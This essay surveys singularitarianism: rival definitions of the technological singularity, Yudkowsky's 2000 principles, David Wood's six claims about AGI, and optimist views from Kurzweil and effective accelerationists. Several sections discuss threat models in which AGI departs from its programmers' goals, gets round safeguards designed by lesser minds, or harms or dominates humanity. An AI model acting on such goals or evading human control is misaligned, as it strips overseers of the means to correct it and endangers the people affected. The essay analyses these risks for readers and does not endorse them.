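# Singularitarianism and the claim that AIs could take control of the world within a few decades

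## What the singularity is taken to mean

Singularitarianism is the view that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves within decades, that such machines would transform human life and be very hard to control, and that what people do beforehand affects whether the change goes well. The name comes from "the singularity", a word that mathematicians, science-fiction writers and, lately, company executives have used in different senses for the transformation itself. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that the world was already in the singularity, and several prominent researchers disagreed. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that the term has no shared definition that the two sides could have used.

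Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that is good only at chess or translation. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. As Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, writers usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come before the singularity, not as the singularity itself, because a machine could equal people and still fail to improve itself much beyond that. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It is separate from ability, because a superintelligent system could be trying to do almost anything.

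### The main definitions

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this connection is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a mathematician and pioneer of the electronic computer who died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The sentence is often quoted as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention machine intelligence. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Close to an essential singularity, the function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann had this technical meaning in mind or just wanted a strong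 word.

The idea of a machine that designs better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought that this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

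Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in a form that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. He also believed that human survival depended on building it early, a view that most people who now quote the passage do not share.

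Good defined the first machine as superior at every intellectual task, including machine design, so it follows almost directly that it could design a better one. The explosion doesn't follow as directly, because progress could still slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Much of the later argument about the singularity is about whether it would.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, first linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*. Transpolitica's 2022 chapter *What is the Singularity?*, by the futurist David Wood, quotes the essay at length. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". He was complaining partly as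 a writer, because he could not write about this transition and so could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) was more exact. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he identified the cause of the coming change as the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". He distinguished his usage from von Neumann's because he thought that, without such entities, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He expected a break by analogy with the difference between animals and people. Animals adapt and invent little faster than natural selection allows, while people can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that anything able to run such trials much faster again would open a period as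 different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

Vinge gave four routes to this point:

1. Engineers build computers that are superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

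Only the first of these is an AI project in the ordinary sense. Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for building up from human minds through networks and interfaces, which he thought was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch. Based on trends in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would be what he called weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in quality. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life would probably not arrive at any human insight, and Vinge suspected that human minds would fall short of a strongly superhuman one in the same way. His claim that prediction fails is most convincing for the strong kind, since we have at least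 some idea of what a very fast person would do.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a general audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. In a passage that Transpolitica reprints, he describes the singularity as a period, rather than an event, in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", from business models to death. As the book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, suggests, Kurzweil sees people as joined to their machines more than left behind by them. He expected human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and the merger of human and machine intelligence by about 2045, dates that Shivam also gives.

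Wood, in the same chapter, tried to combine these strands into a four-part definition. The singularity is an unprecedented and radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by the emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". It takes a decade at most, and its outcome is practically impossible to foresee. Wood presents this definition as fitting well with Vinge's, but it is narrower in one respect. The emergence of a small elite with biologically enhanced brains would count as a singularity under Vinge's definition but not under Wood's, which requires AIs.

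The fourth part seems hard to reconcile with wanting people to act urgently, and Wood responds with an analogy. If a terrorist wired a nuclear weapon to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, nobody could predict when it would go off, but anyone could predict that the result would be devastating. In the same way, he argues, we can expect profound change from superintelligent beings without knowing what they will want. This seems right, but it means that "impossible to foresee" cannot be taken quite literally, even on Wood's own account.

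Wood sets no date for the singularity and prefers to give probabilities, because software breakthroughs and social conditions do not follow the hardware curve. He also rejects a much weaker usage, common in business teaching, in which a singularity is any rapid disruption of an industry by a better technology, as when digital photography replaced film. He notes another usage in which the singularity mainly means that humans fall to second place among intelligent beings. Alan Turing anticipated this outcome in 1951, when he said that we should expect machines to take control.

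### Three schools that do not fit together

By 2007 people were conflating the different meanings, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had founded, he divided discussion of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that people expect the future to bring about as much change as the past did, even though advances in technology speed up further advances. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far,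 and that a world with smarter brains will differ in kind. Its strong claim is that such a world is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The intelligence explosion school is that of Good and Yudkowsky himself. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

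The core claims support one another. It is easy to believe all at once that change speeds up, that smarter minds would make the world strange, and that they could help make still smarter ones. The strong claims are harder to combine. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If Vinge's strong claim is true, the forecast can't work, because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. If the strong form of the intelligence explosion is true, Moore's law would no longer hold, because human engineers would no longer set the pace of progress.

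Kurzweil's dates show the difficulty. He expects human-level machines in about 2029 and the singularity in about 2045, so his trend has to hold for about sixteen years after machines have caught up with people. Vinge, by contrast, thought that better minds would follow shortly after we could build one equal to ours. His own window of 2005 to 2030 is less open to the objection because it extends a trend only up to the horizon. A smooth curve is compatible with an unpredictable future if the curve ends where the unpredictability begins, but not if the same curve is used both to date the singularity and to describe what comes afterwards.

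The other two schools also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. People who expect self-improving AI to rise rapidly to superintelligence are predicting what happens after machines surpass us, which nobody can do on the strong event horizon view. I think the chess example counts against the claim it was meant to illustrate.

Someone who knows what a superior mind is trying to achieve can form reasonable expectations about the outcome without being able to predict each step. A spectator at a chess match, for example, can expect Deep Blue to win without being able to predict its next move.

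Yudkowsky criticized definitions of the singularity that come without an argument. An old FAQ from the Extropians, an early futurist movement, defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made that moment interesting, apart from the definition. He was harsher about what he called apocalyptism, the vague notion that something enormous will happen and that the people who expect it are a cult.

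### Why consciousness is no part of it

Good's definition concerns only what a machine can do, as does the tradition behind it. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that Turing had put metaphysical questions aside by defining thinking as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used "intelligence" for an agent's capacity to optimize the world efficiently, across many domains, according to its preferences. A system could have that capacity whether or not it felt anything. In films, however, the decisive moment often comes when a computer "becomes self-aware" and throws off its programming, and Vinge's description of computers as "awake" encourages this reading.

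Wood adds that "self-awareness" mixes up two things. The first is an AI's ability to review its own code, model its own performance and design improvements. This ability matters a great deal because it could speed up progress, but it is a skill like any other. The second is sentience, which means having thoughts and feelings. The dangers and opportunities he discusses do not depend on sentience.

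Vinge was less clear about this. He listed the arguments of the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose against thinking machines among the reasons the singularity might never come. Searle argues that a computer could behave exactly as if it understood and yet understand nothing. Even if he is right, a machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would still set off Good's explosion. Penrose's objection is more relevant, because he holds that human minds can do things that no computation can, which would limit what computers could do.

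### What people meant in 2026

Most declarations that the singularity has begun use the word to mean accelerating change. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders see it as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar view in a lecture at the October meeting of the International Monetary Fund. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes AI systems that drastically increase the pace of science and technology, and cites as evidence their work on long-standing mathematical problems, their design of viruses and drugs, and their operation of laboratory equipment. Clark quotes Vinge in support, but Vinge's condition was that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress. Systems that supply important insights in some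 fields could speed up science without meeting that condition.

The payments company Stripe departed furthest from the older meanings. It told its investors in a letter that the singularity had begun on January 1, 2026, citing shifts in long-term trends such as a sharp rise in the creation of new firms. Stripe conceded that the term was vague and possibly overused, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*.

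The sceptics mostly had Good's loop in mind. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said. Two South African experts whom TechCentral consulted agreed that the test was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, but disagreed about whether it was under way. Shivam regards this as a threshold that one can check a system against, which is probably too neat. Altman had written in 2025 of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and AI could take over the research gradually, with no obvious day on which the loop closed. In remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point with Vinge's image of a black hole, saying that a traveller who falls past the event horizon notices nothing special at the time.

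The term "superintelligence" has the same problem. Elon Musk declared on November 22 that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. Even a correct proof would show superiority in only one field, while the usual definition requires it in nearly all. But LeCun's example counts only against definitions that include physical skills, and Good's definition, for example, covers only intellectual activities.

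What would settle whether the singularity had happened therefore depends heavily on whose definition one uses:

| Definition | What would count as its having happened | Date its author attached |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam, reporting von Neumann: progress so fast that human affairs cannot continue as we know them | Technology changes life beyond recognition, with or without smarter machines | None |
| Good: an intelligence explosion | A machine outdoes everyone at every intellectual task, and then designs machines that outdo it | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not in the twentieth century |
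| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which old models fail | A superhuman intelligence of any kind, including an enhanced human, drives progress | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil: change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life | People merge with their technology and cease to be mainly biological | About 2045 |
| Wood, for Transpolitica: a sudden break that superior AIs trigger, with unforeseeable results | AIs surpass humans comprehensively, and a radical break follows within about a decade | None; he prefers probabilities |
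| Clark: AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | Research across many fields accelerates markedly because of AI | Already under way in 2026 |

From here on, "the singularity" means a radical break in human history that results from the creation of intelligence greater than human. This is close to Vinge's definition and to the first two parts of Wood's. It leaves out an intelligence explosion, the limit of a decade and the claim that nobody can foresee the outcome. People disagree about these, and including them would class anyone who doubted one of them as doubting the singularity altogether. A person might think that AI will overtake us through decades of ordinary engineering, without a runaway. Another might accept everything Clark says about the pace of science and still think that machines will remain tools.

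On the strong event horizon view, no one can justifiably be confident that the singularity will end well or that it will end in disaster. To be consistent, anyone confident of either outcome needs a weaker view of the horizon and some reason to think they can predict what happens after the singularity.

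## The singularitarian position: possible within decades, hard to control, open in outcome

David Wood, who has the word "singularitarian" on his business card, uses it in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a chapter of the same book as his definition of the singularity, to mean a set of views about AGI. One of them is that AGI could turn out either dreadfully or wonderfully. This avoids confidence about outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with an unpredictable future. Wood's meaning also leaves open whether anyone should want AGI, whereas the definition that made the word known twenty-two years earlier required people to want greater-than-human intelligence and to work for it.

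### How the word changed

According to a glossary circulated on the Extropians' mailing list in December 2001 (*Re: Transhumanist Definitions*), the Extropian Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who "believes the concept of a Singularity". Yudkowsky gave the old definition slightly differently, as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Under either definition, a person could be a singularitarian by holding or promoting an idea, without doing anything about the singularity itself.

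Plus did little with the word. Yudkowsky wanted to build a movement, so he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it, according to a later remark by Yudkowsky quoted on the Alignment Forum. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky was looking for members with time, brains, influence or money, and he was ready to relax the standard of dedication for millionaires because the movement seemed shorter of money than of brains. The charter ruled out discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a future is desirable in principle, a question members were supposed to have settled before they joined. People who wanted to argue about such things were to return to the Extropians' list.

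In September 2000, after John Smart had requested a formal vote on whether to use "Singularians" instead of "Singularitarians", another correspondent on the list proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, replied that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other singularitarian.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil loosened the word again, applying it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This asks for more than the belief Plus required, but it doesn't require a person to want the singularity or work towards it. Someone who reflected on the singularity and resolved to prevent it would seem to qualify. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a glossary entry on a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, records still looser uses, including one for anybody who predicts a singularity,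 which is roughly Plus's original meaning. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that people who kept to the activist sense should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

Yudkowsky's own institute, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, eventually gave up the word "singularity". Singularity University, a teaching venture that opened in Silicon Valley in 2009, had associated the word with general enthusiasm about technology, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay". According to *The Singularity Wars*, the university then bought the "Singularity" brand and the Singularity Summit conference from the institute. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

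The activist sense of the term still put some sympathetic people off. *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016) argues that the singularity is only a space of possibilities, "neither good nor evil in itself", and that advocating it as such would be immoral. The essay also calls the singularity possibly one of the greatest risks and opportunities facing humanity, and Wood would probably count the writer as a singularitarian for saying so.

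### Yudkowsky's principles

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology, "and who works to that end". The extended edition is dated January 1, 2000, but he revised it in April 2001, and its remarks on Friendly AI (his name for AI designed to be benevolent towards people) may come from the revision. In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle an absolute requirement, even for an AI that called itself a singularitarian, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as parts of the definition. The others describe what singularitarians tend to think, and a person can reject any of them and still be a singularitarian.

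The definitional principle Yudkowsky calls Singularity is the loosest of the four. It concerns what a person imagines the event will be like, which he thinks should make surprisingly little difference to what they do. Someone who expects only very fast economic growth and an end to hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects every human to be "uploaded" (copied into a computer) to live in a private paradise. In practice, he says, the vision does affect people, because those who try to picture a far more rational mind start to remodel themselves on it. His claim about effort seems less certain than he suggests, because his examples are all of good futures, apart from one person who declines to predict anything, and someone who expected a bad future would presumably spend their time differently.

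Activism separates Yudkowsky's usage from Plus's. In his sense, a singularitarian acts to make the singularity more likely, and he gives rough figures for how far a person satisfies this principle: 25% for helping when a chance happens to come up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admits that for many people at the time, activism might mean waiting for something to do. *The Plan to Singularity*, from the same year, claims to be the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the singularity, and in it he says he intends to spend his life making it happen. Much of the plan was obsolete within months, once the Singularity Institute existed.

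Ultratechnology is the requirement that the singularity be a natural event triggered by technology. Yudkowsky's test is that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. A new personal philosophy, however brilliant, doesn't count as greater-than-human intelligence because it isn't technology. He says that someone who hopes to bring on Armageddon should call themselves an Armageddonist rather than a singularitarian. He wanted to keep out people who would turn the idea into a religion, and later mockery of the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds" suggests that his worry was reasonable. The principle also counts against fatalism. Yudkowsky writes that a natural event of this kind happens because people make it happen, whereas destiny happens whatever anyone does.

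Under Globalism, a singularitarian must want a singularity for everyone and be willing to share the fate of the majority. Yudkowsky compares the word with "libertarian", which doesn't describe a person who wants liberty only for himself. Someone who works for a singularity in the hope of becoming the first human upload and leaving everybody else behind is therefore not a singularitarian. Motives don't matter, so even a thoroughly selfish person can qualify if the godhood she wants is available to others too. Yudkowsky adds that a singularitarian may believe the singularity will exterminate humanity and go on to better things, as long as she believes it will exterminate her as well.

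Safety is not part of the definition, but Yudkowsky discusses the risk openly in the descriptive principles. One of these, Apotheosis, is the hope of endless growth in mind and strength for every human being, and the end of poverty, cruelty and death. He mentions that 150,000 people die every day. He grants that the future he hopes for may be unattainable. He thinks the most common type of failure is one in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of us, "so we get broken up into spare atoms". He had once been sure that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical. In the revised text he still thinks this "probably true", but he no longer claims to know that such ethics would resemble human kindness.

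He nevertheless held that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. His reasons stand mostly under the principle of Solidarity:

- Any intelligent species that lasts long enough will sooner or later create something smarter than itself, whatever safeguards it sets up. Humanity can't carry on forever with minds of the present kind.
- Somebody will eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. The leading danger he had in mind was a war fought with nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of molecules. An intelligence can at least have a conscience, and people "can rely on it not being blindly destructive".
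- Delay wouldn't change these options, and it would condemn people now alive to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted to keep them. Governments could also enforce a long delay only by coercion, which would drive the key technologies into secret projects, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

The second of these matters most, and it is hard to reconcile with the point about spare atoms. A superintelligence that took people apart to use their material for something else would not be blindly destructive, but it would still kill them. Whether a superintelligence is preferable to a nanotechnology war depends on how likely each is to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky offers no estimates. The argument about delay assumes that nobody could use the extra time to improve the odds, but people could use it to work on Friendly AI, which the revised text introduces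 as a complication.

He even considered the case in which we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He wrote that this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age. He thought it much less attractive than Apotheosis, but the argument shows how little his support for the singularity depended on human survival.

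The principle of Nonsuppression rejects attempts to stop dangerous technologies by force. Yudkowsky was convinced that nanotechnology would lead to a short, planet-wide war and wanted AI to arrive first, but he still opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology. One of his reasons resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking but both end up worse off than if they had held back. For every futurist who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who thinks the reverse, and if they sabotage each other, people with less foresight will develop both technologies instead. He also thought that if democracies banned a technology, only outlaws would have it. He objected only to stopping the development of dangerous technologies, and favoured measures to limit their spread, as with nuclear weapons.

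He gives two further reasons not to suppress technologies. Fear of technology spreads, so a campaign for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end in a bill that regulated everything, including AI. People also can't trust themselves to know which technologies the future needs, and nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for the hardware that AI runs on. He compares trying to steer by suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

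### Wood's six claims as an argument

The possibility of disaster is central to Wood's position, which consists of six claims about AGI: that it is possible, that it could emerge within a few decades, that it would fundamentally change human existence, that it would be very hard to control once it started to emerge, that some of its possible outcomes are deeply harmful, and that others are profoundly good.

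In Transpolitica's chapter, Wood argues that AGI is possible because the brain is a physical system. It follows laws of physics, perhaps including some that nobody fully understands yet, and researchers can in time reproduce more and more of what it does. He answers several objections by asking why a machine could not share whatever the critic points to. For instance, he doubts that telepathy between brains is real, but if it were, artificial brains might communicate by the same means. To critics who can't imagine how a machine would do something, he replies that an audience can't imagine how a conjuring trick works either. These arguments support the claim that nobody has shown a barrier in principle, which is all this step needs, though they don't prove that engineers will succeed.

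Wood argues that the timing of AGI is uncertain because nobody knows how general intelligence arises in the brain. Nobody can therefore say how much work is left, and one breakthrough might lead to a great deal of progress. He gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who told an American newspaper in April 1902 that neither the balloon nor the aeroplane would ever be a practical success. The Wright brothers gave their large public demonstrations in 1908, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel less than a year later, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic non-stop within another ten years. The example shows that an eminent sceptic can be badly wrong, but because it was chosen for its outcome, it can't show how often such breakthroughs come. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, the next chapter of the book, Wood estimates around a 10% chance of AGI by 2030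 and around 50% by 2050.

He argues that AGI could transform the world because the most capable party sometimes takes everything. The fate of every other animal species now depends on humans, who are more intelligent, and software platforms drive weaker competitors out of business. A company with the first AGI might become the most powerful on Earth, and an army with the first AGI might force all others to surrender. Machines would do paid work better and more cheaply than people, and medicine might advance to cures for cancer, dementia and ageing.

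Transpolitica's chapter describes AGI as having as much common sense and general knowledge as any human, but matching other people in these respects doesn't let anyone dominate the world. The comparison with other species only works if the system is well ahead of us, or at least runs in enormous numbers or at great speed. When Wood sums up the stance, he does speak of a system much more intelligent than people can currently comprehend. But he doesn't argue separately that AGI would lead to such a system, and his six claims partly depend on that assumption.

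Wood gives two arguments that AGI would be hard to control. The first is that many technologies had side effects their inventors didn't foresee, such as microplastics, the harm from the insecticide DDT, radiation from nuclear bombs, and misinformation on social media. These examples suggest that unpleasant surprises are likely, but they are weaker evidence that people would be unable to respond, since many countries restricted DDT once they understood the harm. His second argument, a comparison with evolution, is more relevant to control. Natural selection gave humans instinctive goals that they now often decide against, so a sufficiently intelligent system might likewise depart from the goals its programmers gave it. He adds that humans would then be in roughly the same position relative to the system as chimpanzees are relative to us. He therefore thinks people should act before AGI exists.

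An AGI could harm people without malice. Builders who destroy an ant colony to make way for a shopping mall have nothing against ants, and a corporation that pursues profit hard enough can injure people as a side effect. An AGI could do the same on a larger scale if its goals differed from ours, or if it pursued the right goals but made mistakes. Wood rejects the idea that great intelligence brings good ethics. He argues much less for the last claim, that AGI could be wonderful. He mostly infers it from the size of the change, reasonably arguing that a power able to transform medicine and work could do great good if it were designed well.

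All the claims depend on AGI being possible. The claims of great harm and great benefit also depend on the claim that AGI would be transformative, which determines how much is at stake. The date of its arrival affects how soon people have to deal with AGI, but not how dangerous or beneficial it would be. Whether AGI can be controlled doesn't settle whether it would do harm, because a dictator could use a perfectly obedient AGI to do terrible things, and an AGI that nobody controlled might be kind.

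| Claim that a person drops | What is left of the position |
|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Only the problems of narrower AI systems |
| It could come within decades | The same stakes, with much less reason to act now |
| It would transform human existence | A useful, sometimes harmful technology that society can handle like others |
| It would be very hard to control | A danger that lies mainly with whoever owns the AGI |
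| It could be deeply harmful | A case for getting there quickly |
| It could be profoundly good | A case for not building it at all |

The last two rows show why the position depends on both good and harmful outcomes being possible. If AGI could not cause harm, Wood would have no reason to disagree with people who just want to hurry. He would also have little reason to prefer steering AGI to forbidding it if it could not turn out well.

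Most of the claims are only about what could happen, so they are easy to accept but, taken strictly, not very informative. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2050 could agree that it might come within decades and still not consider it urgent. Wood's 50% estimate is a much stronger reason for urgency than the word "could". The six claims also omit the premise that people can affect the outcome, and all six might be true even if nothing anyone did beforehand made a difference. Wood states this premise in his chapter on the shadow, where he says that deliberate and coordinated human action can steer the outcome.

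### What Wood leaves out, and what Yudkowsky put in

Wood thinks the stance has a small following partly because critics notice a group of attitudes, which he calls the "Singularity Shadow", and then dismiss the whole subject. Transpolitica lists seven. Timescale determinism is confidence that AGI will arrive by a particular date. Outcome determinism is confidence that the result is bound to be good, or bound to be bad. Singularity hyping is promoting particular methods, people or companies as the way to AGI. Risk complacency is being willing to overlook the danger in the hope of reaching the singularity sooner. Term overloading is using one word for several conflicting ideas. Anti-regulation fundamentalism is insisting that governments must not pass rules that might slow AI down. Singularity preoccupation is the view that nearer problems, such as climate change, deserve little attention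 because superintelligence will matter so much more.

Yudkowsky's text of 2000 has some features of this shadow but not others. It avoids outcome determinism, since he writes that the good future "can never be a promise". Nonsuppression is close to a textbook case of the hostility to regulation that Wood describes. Risk complacency is harder to judge. Wood has in mind people who want the singularity early enough to save particular lives, as Yudkowsky did for his grandparents. But these people, as Wood describes them, avoid the subject of disaster or try to make it look ridiculous, whereas Yudkowsky discussed human extinction at length under his own name and concluded that people should go faster.

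Wood starts from the same uncertainty about the outcome and recommends caution. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, the preface to the book, warns that the transformation is "likely to be profoundly bad" if people don't pay attention, so he considers the outcome open only if they do. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* gives his recommendations in four areas: analysing a technology's goals and possible outcomes, deciding which characteristics are desirable in it, ensuring that people develop it responsibly, and revising and enforcing the recommendations themselves.

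Yudkowsky and Wood disagree about what the alternative to a fast singularity would be. In 2000 Yudkowsky compared a fast singularity with a world heading for a nanotechnology war, in which delay gained nothing and each day of it meant more deaths. Wood thinks the time before AGI is useful because people can use it to develop better designs and better rules. He also worries about other catastrophes, and argues that society has to work on those too, because a collapse or even a bitter political struggle could ruin the conditions in which people develop AGI. Someone who thought that war was imminent and safety research was hopeless could accept all six of Wood's claims and still agree with Yudkowsky's position in 2000.

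They also disagree about the political effects of regulation. Yudkowsky expected a small safety law to grow into a general clampdown. Transpolitica's chapter argues that a clampdown is more likely without rules, because accidents would pile up until politicians tried to close down the entire AGI project.

"Not complacent" therefore fully describes the later usage but only partly describes the original. Except where the older sense is noted, "singularitarian" here means a person who thinks that the singularity could come within decades and that people should act to make it go well. This definition includes Wood's six claims and the premise about human action, but not the wish for the singularity to come quickly. Yudkowsky later gave up that wish and came to expect catastrophe, but still believed that superintelligence was possible and would transform the world.

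## The case for expecting a good outcome, and the singularitarian answer

Few prominent optimists deny outright that AGI could do serious harm. Kurzweil writes at length about the dangers, and Altman puts a safety problem first in his plan. Both still expect a good outcome, as do self-described effective accelerationists, though their reasons differ.

### The optimists' case

Kurzweil is hopeful mainly because he thinks the superior intelligence will be ours. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes his career as an attempt to correct the picture of AI as an external threat and to prepare the public for a fusion of human and machine. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects people to add to their brains gradually, through implants and robots small enough to travel in the blood, until most of a person's thinking happens outside the original brain tissue.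 He believes the person survives this because a person is an evolving pattern, not a particular collection of molecules. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. According to a Cato Institute review, he calls the stage at which human cognition merges directly with technology the "Fifth Epoch". If he is right, people would not lose control to machines, because the two would no longer be separate.

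He doesn't think this makes the future safe. He concedes that people can misuse every technology, and the dangers he lists range from engineered viruses to AI that nobody controls. For biotechnology and nanotechnology, he recommends building defences before attacks come, watching for dangerous pathogens and, in some cases, imposing limited moratoriums. As the computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil makes clear that such defences are very difficult and that a catastrophe may follow without them.

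He is less reassuring about AI itself, because he thinks a greater intelligence will find a way round any safeguard that a lesser one designs. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adds that an AI general enough to thwart an attack could also carry one out. His remaining remedy is mostly cultural. He expects AI to develop within human society and reflect its values, so he wants people to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge. Hibbard would rather have designers build machines that don't want to get round their safeguards, and use them to find machines that do.

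Even on Kurzweil's dates, human-level machines arrive years before people merge with them, so the argument from merging doesn't cover the years when AI would still be a separate party. After merging, if the artificial part of a mind does nearly all the thinking, what the person wants will depend largely on that part's goals. Merging therefore seems to move the alignment problem inside people's heads without solving it.

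Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours unrestricted technological progress, especially in AGI. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos is a pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. The two start from a theory that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more energy, and they regard life, evolution and intelligence as increasingly fast versions of this process. They also see companies and states as higher-order organisms that compete for resources, and therefore capitalism as a form of intelligence. They then apply the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. From this they conclude that a society that tries many things should adapt faster than one whose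 regulators suppress variety, especially as regulators work from models far too simple for a chaotic system.

The argument from Fisher's theorem is reasonable for ordinary technologies. A company that sells a bad product fails, and its rivals learn something. But selection works only when the failures are small compared with the population. An experiment that kills everyone leaves nothing to select from, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a good outcome in the case in dispute.

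The appeal to physics is weaker. Beff Jezos and bayeslord want people to follow the "will of the universe", and a reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that supporters answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless. If that were true, helping the universe would be equally pointless.

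The movement also has an unusual idea of success. Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and they expect intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets make AI behave well. The commenter calls it a smear to say that they would accept an AI that kills everybody, since they value consciousness and would not want less of it. This is a fair correction, but a future could contain far more consciousness than the present and no human beings. People who share the movement's optimism about technology may not share its view of a good outcome.

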